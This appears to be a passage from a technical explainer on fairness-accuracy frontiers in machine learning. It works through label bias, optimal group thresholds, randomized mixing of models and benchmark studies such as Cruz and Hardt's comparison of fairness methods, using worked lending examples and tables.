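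| Pass mark and scores | Qualified rejected | Unqualified accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, actual scores | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2, actual scores | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| 2, ideal scores | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Lowering the pass mark from 2.5 to 2 closes the equal opportunity gap but reduces accuracy by 2.4 points. Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for the disadvantaged group on which this fair rule is also the most accurate. In one such distribution here, the group's unqualified candidates average 0 instead of 1.

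The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but not that they describe any real population, and more than one ideal distribution can fit the same data. The loss on the actual scores is still real. Since the labels are correct, an employer who used a pass mark of 2 today would accept 15.9% of the unqualified candidates. The practical remedy is to collect better information. When Dutta and colleagues add a second feature for the disadvantaged group, accuracy at parity for that group rises from 90.9% to 92.7%.

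The proof assumes unlimited data, separate rules for each group and no trade-off in the underlying qualities that the features are meant to capture. The main version also assumes equal base rates. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) objects that such assumptions about the data and the classifier are too strong for the result to generalize to real settings, and estimates frontiers for particular model designs instead. Cooper and Abrams add that work relying on the noisy-features explanation rarely supports it with data. The theorem does refute the claim that fairness and accuracy must always conflict, but given these objections, a lender can't use it to determine whether the slope of its own frontier comes from biased data.

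Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define the ideal as a world in which group membership has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. The trade-off disappeared in their simulations of such a world and in US mortgage data they adjusted to approximate it. Base rates are equal in this world by definition, so the result depends on a moral judgement that the observed differences are unjust. Nobody has the fair labels needed to check how closely the adjusted mortgage data approximate this world.

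### An experiment with two sets of labels

A direct test needs two labels for each person, one more biased than the other. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders built such a dataset from the records of 856 students. They showed participants some of each student's characteristics and asked them to guess whether the student would pass. These guesses are one label, and the students' actual results are the other.

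In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained neural networks on the human guesses, using a range of fairness methods at several strengths. They scored the same models against both the guesses and the actual results, averaging over five random splits of the data. The models showed the usual trade-off when scored against the guesses, but accuracy rose as unfairness fell when they were scored against the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. A developer who saw only the scores against the guesses would have thought that reducing unfairness lowered accuracy, when it actually raised it, and might have chosen the wrong method.

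This is the clearest evidence that biased labels can reverse a slope outside a simulation, but it comes from one small dataset. Lenders and Calders also introduced some of the bias deliberately, by priming the guessers against male students. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) later used the same students' data to test a method that builds an explicit assumption about label errors into training. Standard fairness methods did better than this method when judged against the guesses, but worse when judged against the actual results. This agrees with the earlier finding but is hardly independent evidence, because the two papers share a dataset and an author. *ProbLog4Fairness* also tested the method on celebrity photographs, using original and cleaned labels for whether the person's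 mouth was slightly open. Correcting for label errors associated with smiling, blur and high cheekbones improved performance on the cleaned labels and brought the disparities closer to their true level.

Their simulations also show that fairness and accuracy improve together only up to a point. When the groups' true base rates differed, methods that forced equal selection rates removed the real difference along with the bias. Closing the part of a gap that comes from label errors can raise true accuracy, but closing the rest can lower it.

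### Labels that hide a cost

Suppose instead that the loan officers recorded 100 of group B's repayers, all from one neighbourhood, as defaulters, and that the model learned to reject everyone who lives there. It approves 80 of group B's other 100 repayers and 20 of its actual defaulters. Measured against the records, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups and accuracy is 84%, so the lender sees parity, high accuracy and no trade-off. With correct labels, group B's true positive rate is 40%, the gap is 40 points and accuracy is 74%. The middle rule in the lender's first table has the same true figures.

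The fairness axis fails here because the model and the labels share the same bias. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger for a company that screens job applicants by predicting their performance reviews, which are often discriminatory. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) recounts a real case from US health care, where a widely used algorithm treated health costs as a measure of health needs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were sicker on average.

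Checking calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match recorded frequencies, doesn't reveal label bias. In simulations from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label no matter how strong the bias became.

Labels that err in a group's favour can hide a loss of accuracy. If the records list 50 of group B's defaulters as repayers, a rule that closes a gap by approving those 50 people raises measured accuracy by five points but lowers true accuracy by five.

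### Redrawing the frontier with one set of labels

Most developers have only one set of labels, so they should start by finding out whether those labels are observed outcomes, human judgements or stand-ins for something else. Fawkes and colleagues found that 69% of the benchmark datasets they examined had labels that were questionable stand-ins.

The next step is to assume an error rate and recalculate. If the records list a random share ν of group B's repayers as defaulters, then

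estimated repayers = recorded repayers / (1 − ν)

The lender applies this separately to the people each rule approves and the people it rejects, then recomputes accuracy. The results for the three rules in the first table are below.

| Assumed ν | Gap of 80 points | Gap of 40 points | Gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
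| 60% | 63.0% | 73.0% | 83.0% |

The apparent loss from closing the gap disappears at an error rate of 20%, and above that the fairest rule is the most accurate. This break-even rate belongs next to the plot. The lender can also check whether the actual error rate is higher. At 20%, 25 of group B's 300 recorded defaulters, or about 8%, would really be repayers. If the lender rechecks a random sample of those 300 and finds that clearly more than 8% repaid, the downward slope comes from errors in the labels.

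The records also limit ν to at most 60%. The last rule approves 200 people from group B, of whom 80 are recorded repayers, and a higher error rate would imply more than 200 repayers among them. Favier and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to test whether random label errors could explain the difference between two groups with equal true base rates. One of their toy datasets is consistent with any shared base rate from one third to two thirds, while another is consistent with none. They conclude that one can't tell from the data alone which correction is right.

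A small sample with both kinds of label can supply that information, and the estimate needn't be exact. In a simulation by Adriaensen and colleagues with a true error rate of 30%, accuracy was highest when they assumed the correct rate, but it fell only slightly when the assumed rate was close. They advise against learning the error rate and the classifier together from biased labels, because different combinations of the two can fit those labels equally well.

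The formula works only for random errors, so it would miss the neighbourhood case. Fawkes and colleagues offer a more cautious tool that calculates the smallest and largest fairness gap compatible with a given amount of label error. The range is often too wide to be useful. They found demographic parity the least sensitive of the common measures.

Recalculation also leaves the models unchanged. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) distinguishes errors in test labels, which make a fairness audit unreliable, from errors in training labels, which the model can learn. To study training-label errors, developers can add known errors to labels they trust and retrain, an approach that *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) prefers to assuming an error rate. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label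 Bias, and Proxies* did this by changing between 0% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This substantially changed the group's true positive rate and affected fairness much more than removing the group's data did. A lender that suspects errors in its training labels should therefore retrain under several assumed error rates before redrawing the frontier, since its existing models may not include the best ones for the true labels.

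## When the best achievable frontier is nearly flat

If the measures respond to harm and the labels are right, any slope left in the best achievable frontier comes from the task itself. Its steepness depends largely on how many people the decision maker is unsure about. Suppose a lender's applicants come from two groups of equal size. The lender knows every applicant's true probability of repaying, given the information on the application form, but it doesn't know who will repay.

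| Probability of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 (average 0.9) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.7, evenly spread | 40% | 40% |
| Below 0.3 (average 0.1) | 10% | 50% |

In the middle band, each percentage point of probability contains 1% of each group, a density of 1. The most accurate rule approves everyone with a probability above 0.5 and is right 78% of the time in both groups. It approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the demographic parity gap is 40 percentage points.

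### The best rule for a given gap

To narrow the gap, the lender has to reject some people in group A whom it would have approved, or approve some in group B whom it would have rejected. Rejecting an applicant who repays with probability p lowers the chance of a correct decision from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1. The loss is 0.02 for an applicant at 0.51 and 0.80 for one at 0.90, so changing the decisions closest to the cut-off reduces accuracy the least.

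To find the best combination of changes, the lender can put a price λ on the gap and choose the rule that minimizes

error rate + λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B)

The gap here is signed, without the absolute value, so the lender can treat each applicant separately. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all N applicants. Approving one more person from group A changes the expected error rate by (1 − 2p)/N and raises that group's selection rate by 1/(π_A N). The approval is worthwhile if 2p − 1 is greater than λ/π_A. In group B an approval narrows the gap, so the sign of λ flips. Sharma and colleagues give the resulting rule as a pair of thresholds:

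- in group A, approve if p > 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)
- in group B, approve if p > 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

The equal opportunity gap gives thresholds of a different form. Approving an applicant raises their group's true positive rate in proportion to p, because only people who would repay count towards that rate. Let r_A be the share of all applicants who are in group A and would repay, and define r_B the same way for group B. The thresholds are then 1/(2 − λ/r_A) for group A and 1/(2 + λ/r_B) for group B.

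*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that no rule with an equal or smaller gap is more accurate. The proof assumes that the lender may use group membership and that probabilities vary smoothly, without many people at exactly the same value. Wilms and Heitz extend the result to other utilities and many other fairness measures. For some of those measures, but never for selection rates, the best rule can approve people below a threshold instead of above it, which favours the applicants least likely to repay.

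### Why the first reductions are nearly free

The weight λ is also the slope of the frontier. The best rule at a given λ minimizes error plus λ times the gap, so on the plot every other rule lies on or below the straight line with slope λ through the best rule's point. The frontier touches this line at that point without crossing it, so its slope there is also λ.

The most accurate rule ignores the gap (λ = 0), and the frontier is level there. As λ rises, the lender moves left along the frontier, and the slope gets steeper. With two groups of equal size, the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ.

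| λ (slope) | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Selection rates | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 70% and 30% | 40 points | 78.00% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 65% and 35% | 30 points | 77.75% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 77.00% |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 55% and 45% | 10 points | 75.75% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 74.00% |

A short calculation gives the accuracy column. To narrow the gap by D, the lender moves each threshold by D/2. With a density of 1, this changes the decision for a share D/2 of each group. The loss per changed decision runs from 0 at the old threshold to D at the new one, an average of D/2. The total loss of accuracy is

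D/2 × D/2 = D²/4

Narrowing the gap by 10 points therefore lowers accuracy by 0.25 points, narrowing it by 20 lowers accuracy by 1 point, and narrowing it by 40 lowers accuracy by 4 points. Closing the first half of the gap accounts for only a quarter of the total accuracy loss.

Zeng and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for demographic parity and equal opportunity: each further cut in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. When a frontier stops short of parity, this gives a lower bound on the remaining loss. If the lender had traced its frontier only as far as a gap of 20 points, where the slope is 0.10, it could infer that closing the rest would lower accuracy by at least 20 × 0.10 = 2 points. The actual loss is 3 points. The inference is safe only for the best achievable frontier, since a frontier drawn from trained models can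 bend either way.

The cost also depends on the groups' sizes and on how many people are near the cut-off. If h_A and h_B are the densities there,

loss of accuracy ≈ D² / (h_A/π_A + h_B/π_B)

With equal groups and a density of 0.25 instead of 1, narrowing the gap by 20 points would lower accuracy by 4 points instead of 1. The loss would be smaller if one group were small. If group B made up 10% of applicants and both densities were 1, the same reduction would lower accuracy by only 0.36 points. The best rule would change group A's threshold only slightly, to 0.52, and lower group B's to 0.32. Accuracy within group B would fall by 3.2 points, but the group is so small that overall accuracy would barely change. A frontier can therefore be flat because one group is small, so the plot should come with each group's accuracy.

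### Where the approximation fails

The formula is exact for this lender only because applicants' probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, which is as far as the thresholds have to move. Suppose the even spread ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, and the next applicants had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Closing the first 10 points of the gap would still lower accuracy by 0.25 points. Closing the next 10 would lower it by another 2.5 points, because each changed decision would be 50 percentage points less likely to be correct. The total loss would be 2.75 points, while the formula gives 1.

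The frontier can also lose its level start when the lender has only coarse data. A lender that knows only which of five income bands an applicant belongs to has at most five different probabilities in each group. Suppose the one closest to the cut-off is 0.6, in group A. Even the smallest reduction in the gap made there lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 per changed decision, so with groups of equal size the slope starts at 0.10. To reach a gap between two such steps, the lender has to approve some people in the same band and reject others at random, as Zeng and colleagues show. The frontier is then a chain of straight segments.

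The effect of small adjustments also depends on where the lender starts. If the lender minds bad loans less than lost customers and uses a cut-off of 1/3, its first small adjustments barely reduce utility. They affect accuracy more, because the lender did not start from the most accurate rule. Accuracy may rise or fall, depending on which group's threshold moves and in which direction.

Finally, the thresholds above require the lender to know each applicant's group. If the law or the data rules that out, the lender can only use what the other features suggest. Let q be the probability, given those features, that an applicant belongs to group A, and let p be the probability of repaying given the same features. For two groups of equal size, the result in Zeng and colleagues becomes

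approve if p > 1/2 + λ(2q − 1)

With λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.66 for an applicant who is 90% likely, given their features, to belong to group A, 0.50 for one whose features give no information about group, and 0.34 for one who is 90% likely to belong to group B. Menon and Williamson (2017) derive a rule of the same kind in *The cost of fairness in classification*. This kind of rule is less precise than separate thresholds because it treats some members of each group as if they belonged to the other.

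The sharp drop in accuracy that Tang and colleagues found near equalized odds occurs in this setting, when the features only partly encode group membership. Their classifiers make no random decisions, so the drop doesn't contradict a smoothly steepening frontier. A lender that may randomize can replace the drop with a straight line by mixing the last rule before it with rejecting everyone. The drop is a real limit for lenders that can't justify random decisions.

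### One task, several slopes

A perfect predictor has no equal opportunity gap, but its demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates, as in the earlier lending example. With two equally sized groups and base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B, that gap is 20 points. If both groups must have the same selection rate of s%, with s between 30 and 50, then at least (50 − s)% of decisions in group A and (s − 30)% in group B are wrong. These minimum error rates add up to 20 points for any such s, so equal selection rates reduce the best achievable accuracy over the whole population by 10 points.

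Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a general lower bound of this kind on the groups' joint error when base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates it as a bound on the worse-off group's error rate, which under demographic parity is at least half the difference in base rates, or 10% here.

The perfect predictor's frontier also has a different shape. It is a straight line with a slope of 1/2, because no applicant is near the cut-off and so every changed decision is certain to be a mistake. Menon and Williamson find the same contrast in their examples, where the trade-off is linear when the features completely determine the label and curved when probabilities change gradually.

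The lender example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The base rates are 66% in group A and 34% in group B. With the scores described above, the true positive rates are 86.4% in group A and 61.8% in group B. Thresholds of about 0.60 for group A and 0.38 for group B bring both rates to 77.8%. The next table gives the best accuracy under three kinds of parity, first with those scores and then with perfect prediction for the same applicants.

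| Information | No constraint | Equal error rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's scores | 78.0% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.0% |

With the lender's scores, parity does not reduce accuracy under one fairness measure, but reduces it by 1.3 points under another and by 4 points under the third. A lender with a negligibility margin of 0.02 would call the equal opportunity frontier flat and the demographic parity frontier sloped, although the applicants and their probabilities are the same.

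The last column also shows that a flatter frontier isn't necessarily a better one. Requiring equal selection rates lowers accuracy by 4 points with the lender's scores and by 16 with perfect prediction, but perfect prediction is still 10 points more accurate at parity. The lender's frontier is flatter because its information is worse. Because 40% of applicants score between 0.3 and 0.7, many of the lender's decisions are close to guesses, and changing them loses little expected accuracy. If the lender bought better data, the frontier could get steeper even as accuracy rose at every gap in selection rates. A claim that fairness barely reduces accuracy should therefore specify the inputs used for prediction.

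### Which group bears the loss

Overall accuracy doesn't show how a loss is split between groups. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, instead plot the two groups' error rates against each other. In their main model, a rule is fairer when the difference between these error rates is smaller. One rule beats another if it does at least as well on group A's error, group B's error and the difference between them, and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule beats form their fairness-accuracy frontier. The ordinary Pareto frontier uses only the two error rates.

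The shape of the frontier depends on a property of the inputs, which you can check by finding the best rule for group A and the best rule for group B.

- Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best rule. Liang and colleagues suggest frequent changes of address as an example. Among high-income borrowers these may signal a move to a better job, and among low-income borrowers an eviction, so a rule that reads the signal correctly for one group misreads it for the other.
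- Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error under its own best rule and does no worse than the other group even under the other group's best rule. This can happen when hospitals keep more accurate records for high-income patients.

If the inputs are group-balanced, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the ordinary Pareto frontier, so moving along it always lowers one group's error and raises the other's. A reform that raised both groups' errors to narrow the difference between them could never be justified, because some other rule would give both groups lower errors and a smaller difference.

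If the inputs are group-skewed, the frontier has an extra stretch where both groups' errors rise as the difference between them falls, and there is no better way to reduce the difference with the available information. Liang and colleagues give an extreme example. Half of each group is truly positive, and the only input is a signal that is always right for group A but only 60% of the time for group B. In the table below, ignoring the signal means tossing a coin.

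| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 80% |
| Ignore it for a random half of everyone | 25% | 45% | 20 points | 65% |
| Ignore it for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Ignore it for 80% of group A only | 40% | 40% | 0 | 60% |

The first three rules don't use group membership and lie on a straight line. At the end of that line, errors are equal across groups but the predictions are useless to the lender. Some people would still accept losses for both groups in exchange for equality. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose more equal allocations that left everyone with less.

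The fourth rule requires knowing who belongs to group A. It reaches parity with 10 points more accuracy than the third, but it does so by levelling down. Group A's error rises from 0 to 40%, while group B's stays at the lowest level the signal allows, which following the signal already achieves.

The ordinary Pareto frontier also shrinks to a single point when a rule can use group membership. Such a rule can treat the groups separately and give each its lowest possible error at the same time, so no other rule improves on either error. On a plot of one group's error against the other's, all conflict seems to have disappeared.

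The groups no longer compete for accuracy, but they can still fare very differently. In the signal example, the single point is an error of 0 for group A and 40% for group B. Liang and colleagues show that if the difference between the groups' errors also counts, the frontier is a line starting at that point. The worse-off group's error stays at its minimum along the line, while the better-off group's error rises. The line shrinks to a point only if the two minimum errors are equal, as they are for the lender with 78% accuracy in both groups, but only because that example is symmetrical.

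Real groups often differ in how predictable they are. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) used age to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota. Compared with guessing the average, using age improved predictions roughly ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Differences like this would not disappear even if each group had its own best model.

The result describes the direction of the trade-off more than its size. The trade-off in overall accuracy can still be steep with group-balanced inputs or negligible with group-skewed ones. The main model also assumes that the same kind of error defines both accuracy and fairness, though Liang and colleagues extend the result to cases where the two differ. If the number of positive decisions is fixed, the worse-off group's error may not stay at its minimum along the line. *Inference for an Algorithmic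 Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) builds statistical tests on this framework.

### Conditions for a truly flat frontier

A frontier can be nearly flat without meeting all of the following conditions. Some apply only to certain measures, and a small gap or many borderline cases can be enough. The evidence for each condition has to come from estimated probabilities, which add their own errors.

- The most accurate rule already has a small gap. Compute the gap at the cut-off that maximizes accuracy. If the lender can use group membership, closing a demographic parity gap never has to cost more than the gap times the smaller group's share of the population. With equal groups, a gap of 4 points costs at most 2 points of accuracy. The frontier is then short as well as flat.

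- Many people in both groups are close to the cut-off. Plot the predicted probabilities for each group separately, after checking that they match observed frequencies. With equal groups, a density of 1 and a negligibility margin of 0.01, the lender can narrow the demographic parity gap by up to 20 points. The density has to hold across the whole range that the thresholds cross, not just at 0.5.

- One group is a small part of the population. Its share of the data shows this directly. The flatness is real for overall accuracy, but the small group's own accuracy may fall sharply, so compare accuracy within each group at both ends of the frontier.

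- Base rates are similar, if the measure is demographic parity. Compare them using labels that have passed the checks for bias. If they differ widely and the frontier is still flat, weak inputs are a likely reason. Adding informative features should then raise the frontier and may make it steeper.

- The model identifies positives about equally well in each group, if the measure is equal opportunity. Compare the true positive rates at the most accurate cut-off. They converge as prediction approaches perfection, so unlike demographic parity, this measure can become cheaper to satisfy as the data improve.

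- The groups' lowest possible error rates are similar, if the measure is equal error. Fit a separate model to each group and compare the errors on held-out data. A persistent difference means that the lender can reach parity only by making decisions worse for the more predictable group or by finding better inputs for the other.

- The lender can use group membership, or doesn't need it. It isn't needed if the same rule is best for both groups and already gives them equal rates. Tang and colleagues prove a version of this for equalized odds: if each group's best classifier has the same true positive and true negative rates, one shared classifier can be both perfectly fair and as accurate as possible only when the groups' decision boundaries coincide. To check, train a model on each group and apply both models to the same applicants. If they disagree about many people, a single rule for everyone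 will have a steeper frontier than separate thresholds would.

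## Building the frontier from a wide enough set of methods

The thresholds in the previous section trace the best achievable frontier only for a lender that knows every applicant's true probability of repaying. A developer has estimates from trained models instead, so the shape of the plotted frontier depends on which models the developer includes.

### The procedure

1. Split the data three ways. Models learn from the training set, the developer chooses among them on the validation set, and the test set supplies the final figures. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used 60% of their data for training and 20% for each of the other two.

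2. Train strong models with no fairness constraint. Try several kinds, such as logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Gradient boosting is hard to beat on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet).

3. Add fairness methods that work at different stages. Preprocessing alters the training data, for instance by reweighing it. Inprocessing alters the training itself, for instance with a penalty on the gap. Postprocessing leaves the trained model alone and alters its decisions, usually through group-specific thresholds.

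4. Sweep the settings. Run each method's fairness strength from zero up to a level that should reach parity. Vary ordinary hyperparameters too, such as the learning rate or the number of trees, because they can move the gap even in a model with no fairness constraint.

5. Choose candidates on the validation set, since picking the best points on the test set makes the frontier look better than it is. Fit any group-specific thresholds on the validation set as well.

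6. Remove the dominated models, again using validation figures.

7. Report the remaining models on the test set. A few will turn out to be dominated there. Leave them on the plot, because deleting them would be another round of selection, this time on the test data.

The unadjusted version of each model should stay among the candidates, so that a developer can still choose it if an adjustment widens the fairness gap. Narla fitted group-specific thresholds on training data, and the thresholds widened the demographic parity gap in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05.

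### Mixing two models

A developer can fill the space between two models without training a third. Each applicant gets a decision from model f with probability w and from model g otherwise. If d is the signed gap (group A's rate minus group B's), then on average

accuracy of the mix = w × accuracy(f) + (1 − w) × accuracy(g)

gap of the mix = |w × d(f) + (1 − w) × d(g)|

If two models favour the same group, a random mix of them lies on the straight line between their points. An even mix of M4 and M6 from the lender's first frontier would have an accuracy of 0.8035 and a gap of 0.03. If the models favour different groups, the mix has a smaller gap than the point on that line with the same accuracy. Suppose f has an accuracy of 0.81 and a true positive rate 20 points higher for group A, while g has an accuracy of 0.80 and a true positive rate 10 points higher for group B. Neither model is near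 parity, but using f for a random third of applicants and g for the rest brings the gap to 0 at an accuracy of 0.803.

Hou and Zhang (2024) state in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* that randomized classifiers form the convex hull of ordinary ones, meaning that they include every mixture of them. A frontier with mixing therefore never bends inwards, and a penalty method can reach every part of it. This holds for accuracy and gaps in rates, but not for precision, which doesn't average in the same way.

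Many published plots join their points with straight lines, which is correct only if the decision maker may randomize. Otherwise the frontier should be drawn as steps. With randomization, two applicants with identical forms can get different decisions, and results are harder to reproduce. Narla got different figures from identical runs of Fairlearn's threshold tool, and found that this was because the tool chose randomly between thresholds without a fixed seed.

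### How a narrow set misleads

If every method in the set stops at a similar fairness gap, the points cluster, and readers can easily mistake this for the absence of a trade-off. Defrance and colleagues ran ten fairness methods, each at several strengths, on neural networks that predict public health insurance coverage from US census data. In one comparison, they measured the largest relative difference between a group's selection rate and the average, for sex, age and race separately. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached under each of three limits on that difference.

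| Limit | Seven of the methods | Exponentiated gradient | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.6% to 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| 0.30 | none met the limit | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.10 | none met the limit | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The tenth method met none of these limits. Exponentiated gradient is an inprocessing method that trains a series of models on reweighted data.

A team with only the seven methods would see a tight group of points at almost the same accuracy, none close to parity. If the team added exponentiated gradient, it would conclude that tightening the limit from 0.50 to 0.30 lowers accuracy by more than six points. With thresholds, the same tightening lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the seven methods might have met the stricter limits at higher strengths, since Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that filling every cell would require trying many more strengths.

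A weak base model can also make it look as if fairness requires a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a team's only fairness method works with logistic regression, and the team gets the following results.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, no constraint | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| ~~Logistic regression, no constraint~~ | ~~0.81~~ | ~~0.20~~ |
| Logistic regression with a fairness penalty | 0.80 | 0.02 |

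Gradient boosting dominates the unconstrained logistic regression, so accuracy along the frontier falls from 0.86 to 0.80. Switching to a weaker kind of model accounts for five of those six percentage points, and the penalty accounts for one. The team can see this only if it trains the unconstrained version of every base model and records the results before removing dominated models.

### Testing fairness methods against simple thresholds

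In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalizing error rates by setting group-specific thresholds on a trained model. Hundreds of later papers proposed more elaborate methods and claimed better results. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted the comparisons behind those claims. First, researchers often applied the new method and the thresholds to different base models, so a better base model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Second, they usually set the thresholds to equalize error rates exactly but let the new method leave some gap between groups, which allowed it to keep more accuracy.

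To correct both errors, Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models. They used 20 algorithm pairings:

- gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression without any fairness method (4)
- two preprocessing methods, learned fair representations and correlation remover, with each of those four (8)
- exponentiated gradient with each of the four (4)
- grid search, a related inprocessing method, with all but neural networks (3)
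- FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints (1)

Cruz and Hardt trained each pairing with 50 random hyperparameter settings, which produced 1,000 models per scenario. The five census tasks were predicting income, commuting time, public health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment, and each dataset covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They ran every task with four racial groups and again with two, and added a medical survey as an eleventh scenario. They measured fairness by the equalized odds gap.

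Unprocessing corrects for differences between base models by removing the effect of a fairness constraint from a model's decisions while keeping its scores. These figures are invented to show the steps.

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained without a constraint | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| B, trained with a constraint | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| B after unprocessing | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| A with thresholds for a gap of 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

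1. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the original results don't settle which is better.
2. Keep B's scores but discard its decisions. On validation data, find the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap. B's accuracy rises to 0.81 and its gap widens to 0.28.
3. Do the same for A, which hardly changes because nothing constrained it. A is now one point more accurate than B, with both models free of any constraint.
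4. Set A's thresholds again, this time for a gap of at most 0.05. A reaches 0.80 and dominates the original B.

If B had been the more accurate model after unprocessing, Cruz and Hardt would have applied the thresholds to B's scores instead.

The correction for different gaps is a way to set thresholds for any permitted gap r. Each group's scores offer a range of possible false positive rates (FPR) and true positive rates (TPR). The method picks one pair per group to minimize

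error rate = sum over groups of [n × FPR + m × (1 − TPR)]

where n and m are the shares of the whole population who are in that group and have a negative or a positive label. The FPRs of any two groups may differ by at most r, and so may the TPRs. Everything in the problem is linear, so standard software usually solves it in seconds. At r = 0, all groups must have the same pair of rates, and the method may have to randomize some decisions in the more predictable groups to bring them down to it. In one example in the paper, allowing a gap of 0.05 removed the need to randomize.

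In every scenario, the most accurate model with thresholds applied matched or dominated all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt chose that model by its validation accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. On the five main tasks, it always used gradient boosting, and its accuracy ranged from 71.3% for commuting time to 83.1% for employment.

The other methods are still useful. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method: correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for changes of address. Those methods produced better scores, and thresholds then closed the gap. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may partly explain why some fairness methods beat plain gradient boosting on accuracy. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long to train. The whole study used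 about 20,500 processor hours, but a team that can't run such a large search could start by tuning gradient boosting well and then setting thresholds.

The choice of groups had a large effect on the frontier's length. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups but 0.16 with only the two largest, white and Black. With two groups, the gap was below 0.01 on the employment and change-of-address tasks. A frontier for either task would be flat because there is almost no gap to close. Cruz and Hardt advise against using the two-group versions of these tasks to compare fairness methods.

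### How far the result extends

The experiments cover only tabular data. On images or text, a model's scores may be much further from the true probabilities, and thresholds are theoretically guaranteed to work well only when the two are close. A 2017 paper by Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which thresholds are not optimal, though the study found none among its 11,000 models. The medical survey was far smaller than the census datasets and its confidence intervals were wide, so a "match" there is weak evidence. The study also covers only gaps in error rates. It does not cover measures such as equal precision, for which the best rule can favour people below a threshold, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

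Later evidence is mostly indirect. In Defrance and colleagues' benchmark, thresholds did very well on yes-or-no decisions but badly on AUC, the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative. AUC was about 69% with thresholds, compared with 81.2% for the unmodified network and for one of the penalty methods. Thresholds turn scores into decisions and discard the ranking, so a lender that needs fair scores for pricing should include methods built to produce them.

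Narla's eight evaluations don't settle the question either, because they didn't compare thresholds with any other fairness method. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows theoretically that the best fair rules are still threshold corrections when several sensitive attributes matter at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes the older view that inprocessing typically gives the best trade-off, because it optimizes accuracy and fairness together. Cruz and Hardt's results contradict that view for tabular data when fairness is measured by error rates. The question is open for other kinds of data, so a developer should include both threshold corrections and inprocessing.

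### Searching over architectures

Changing the model itself sometimes works better than adding a fairness method. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 neural network architectures to identify faces, using different hyperparameters across 355 runs. A network made an error if the photo it placed closest to a given face showed someone else. To calculate rank disparity, their fairness measure, they counted how many photos of other people the network placed closer to each photo than one of the same person, then took the difference between the averages for men and women. Among networks with an error below 30%, error and disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other), so choosing the most accurate network did not guarantee a fair one.

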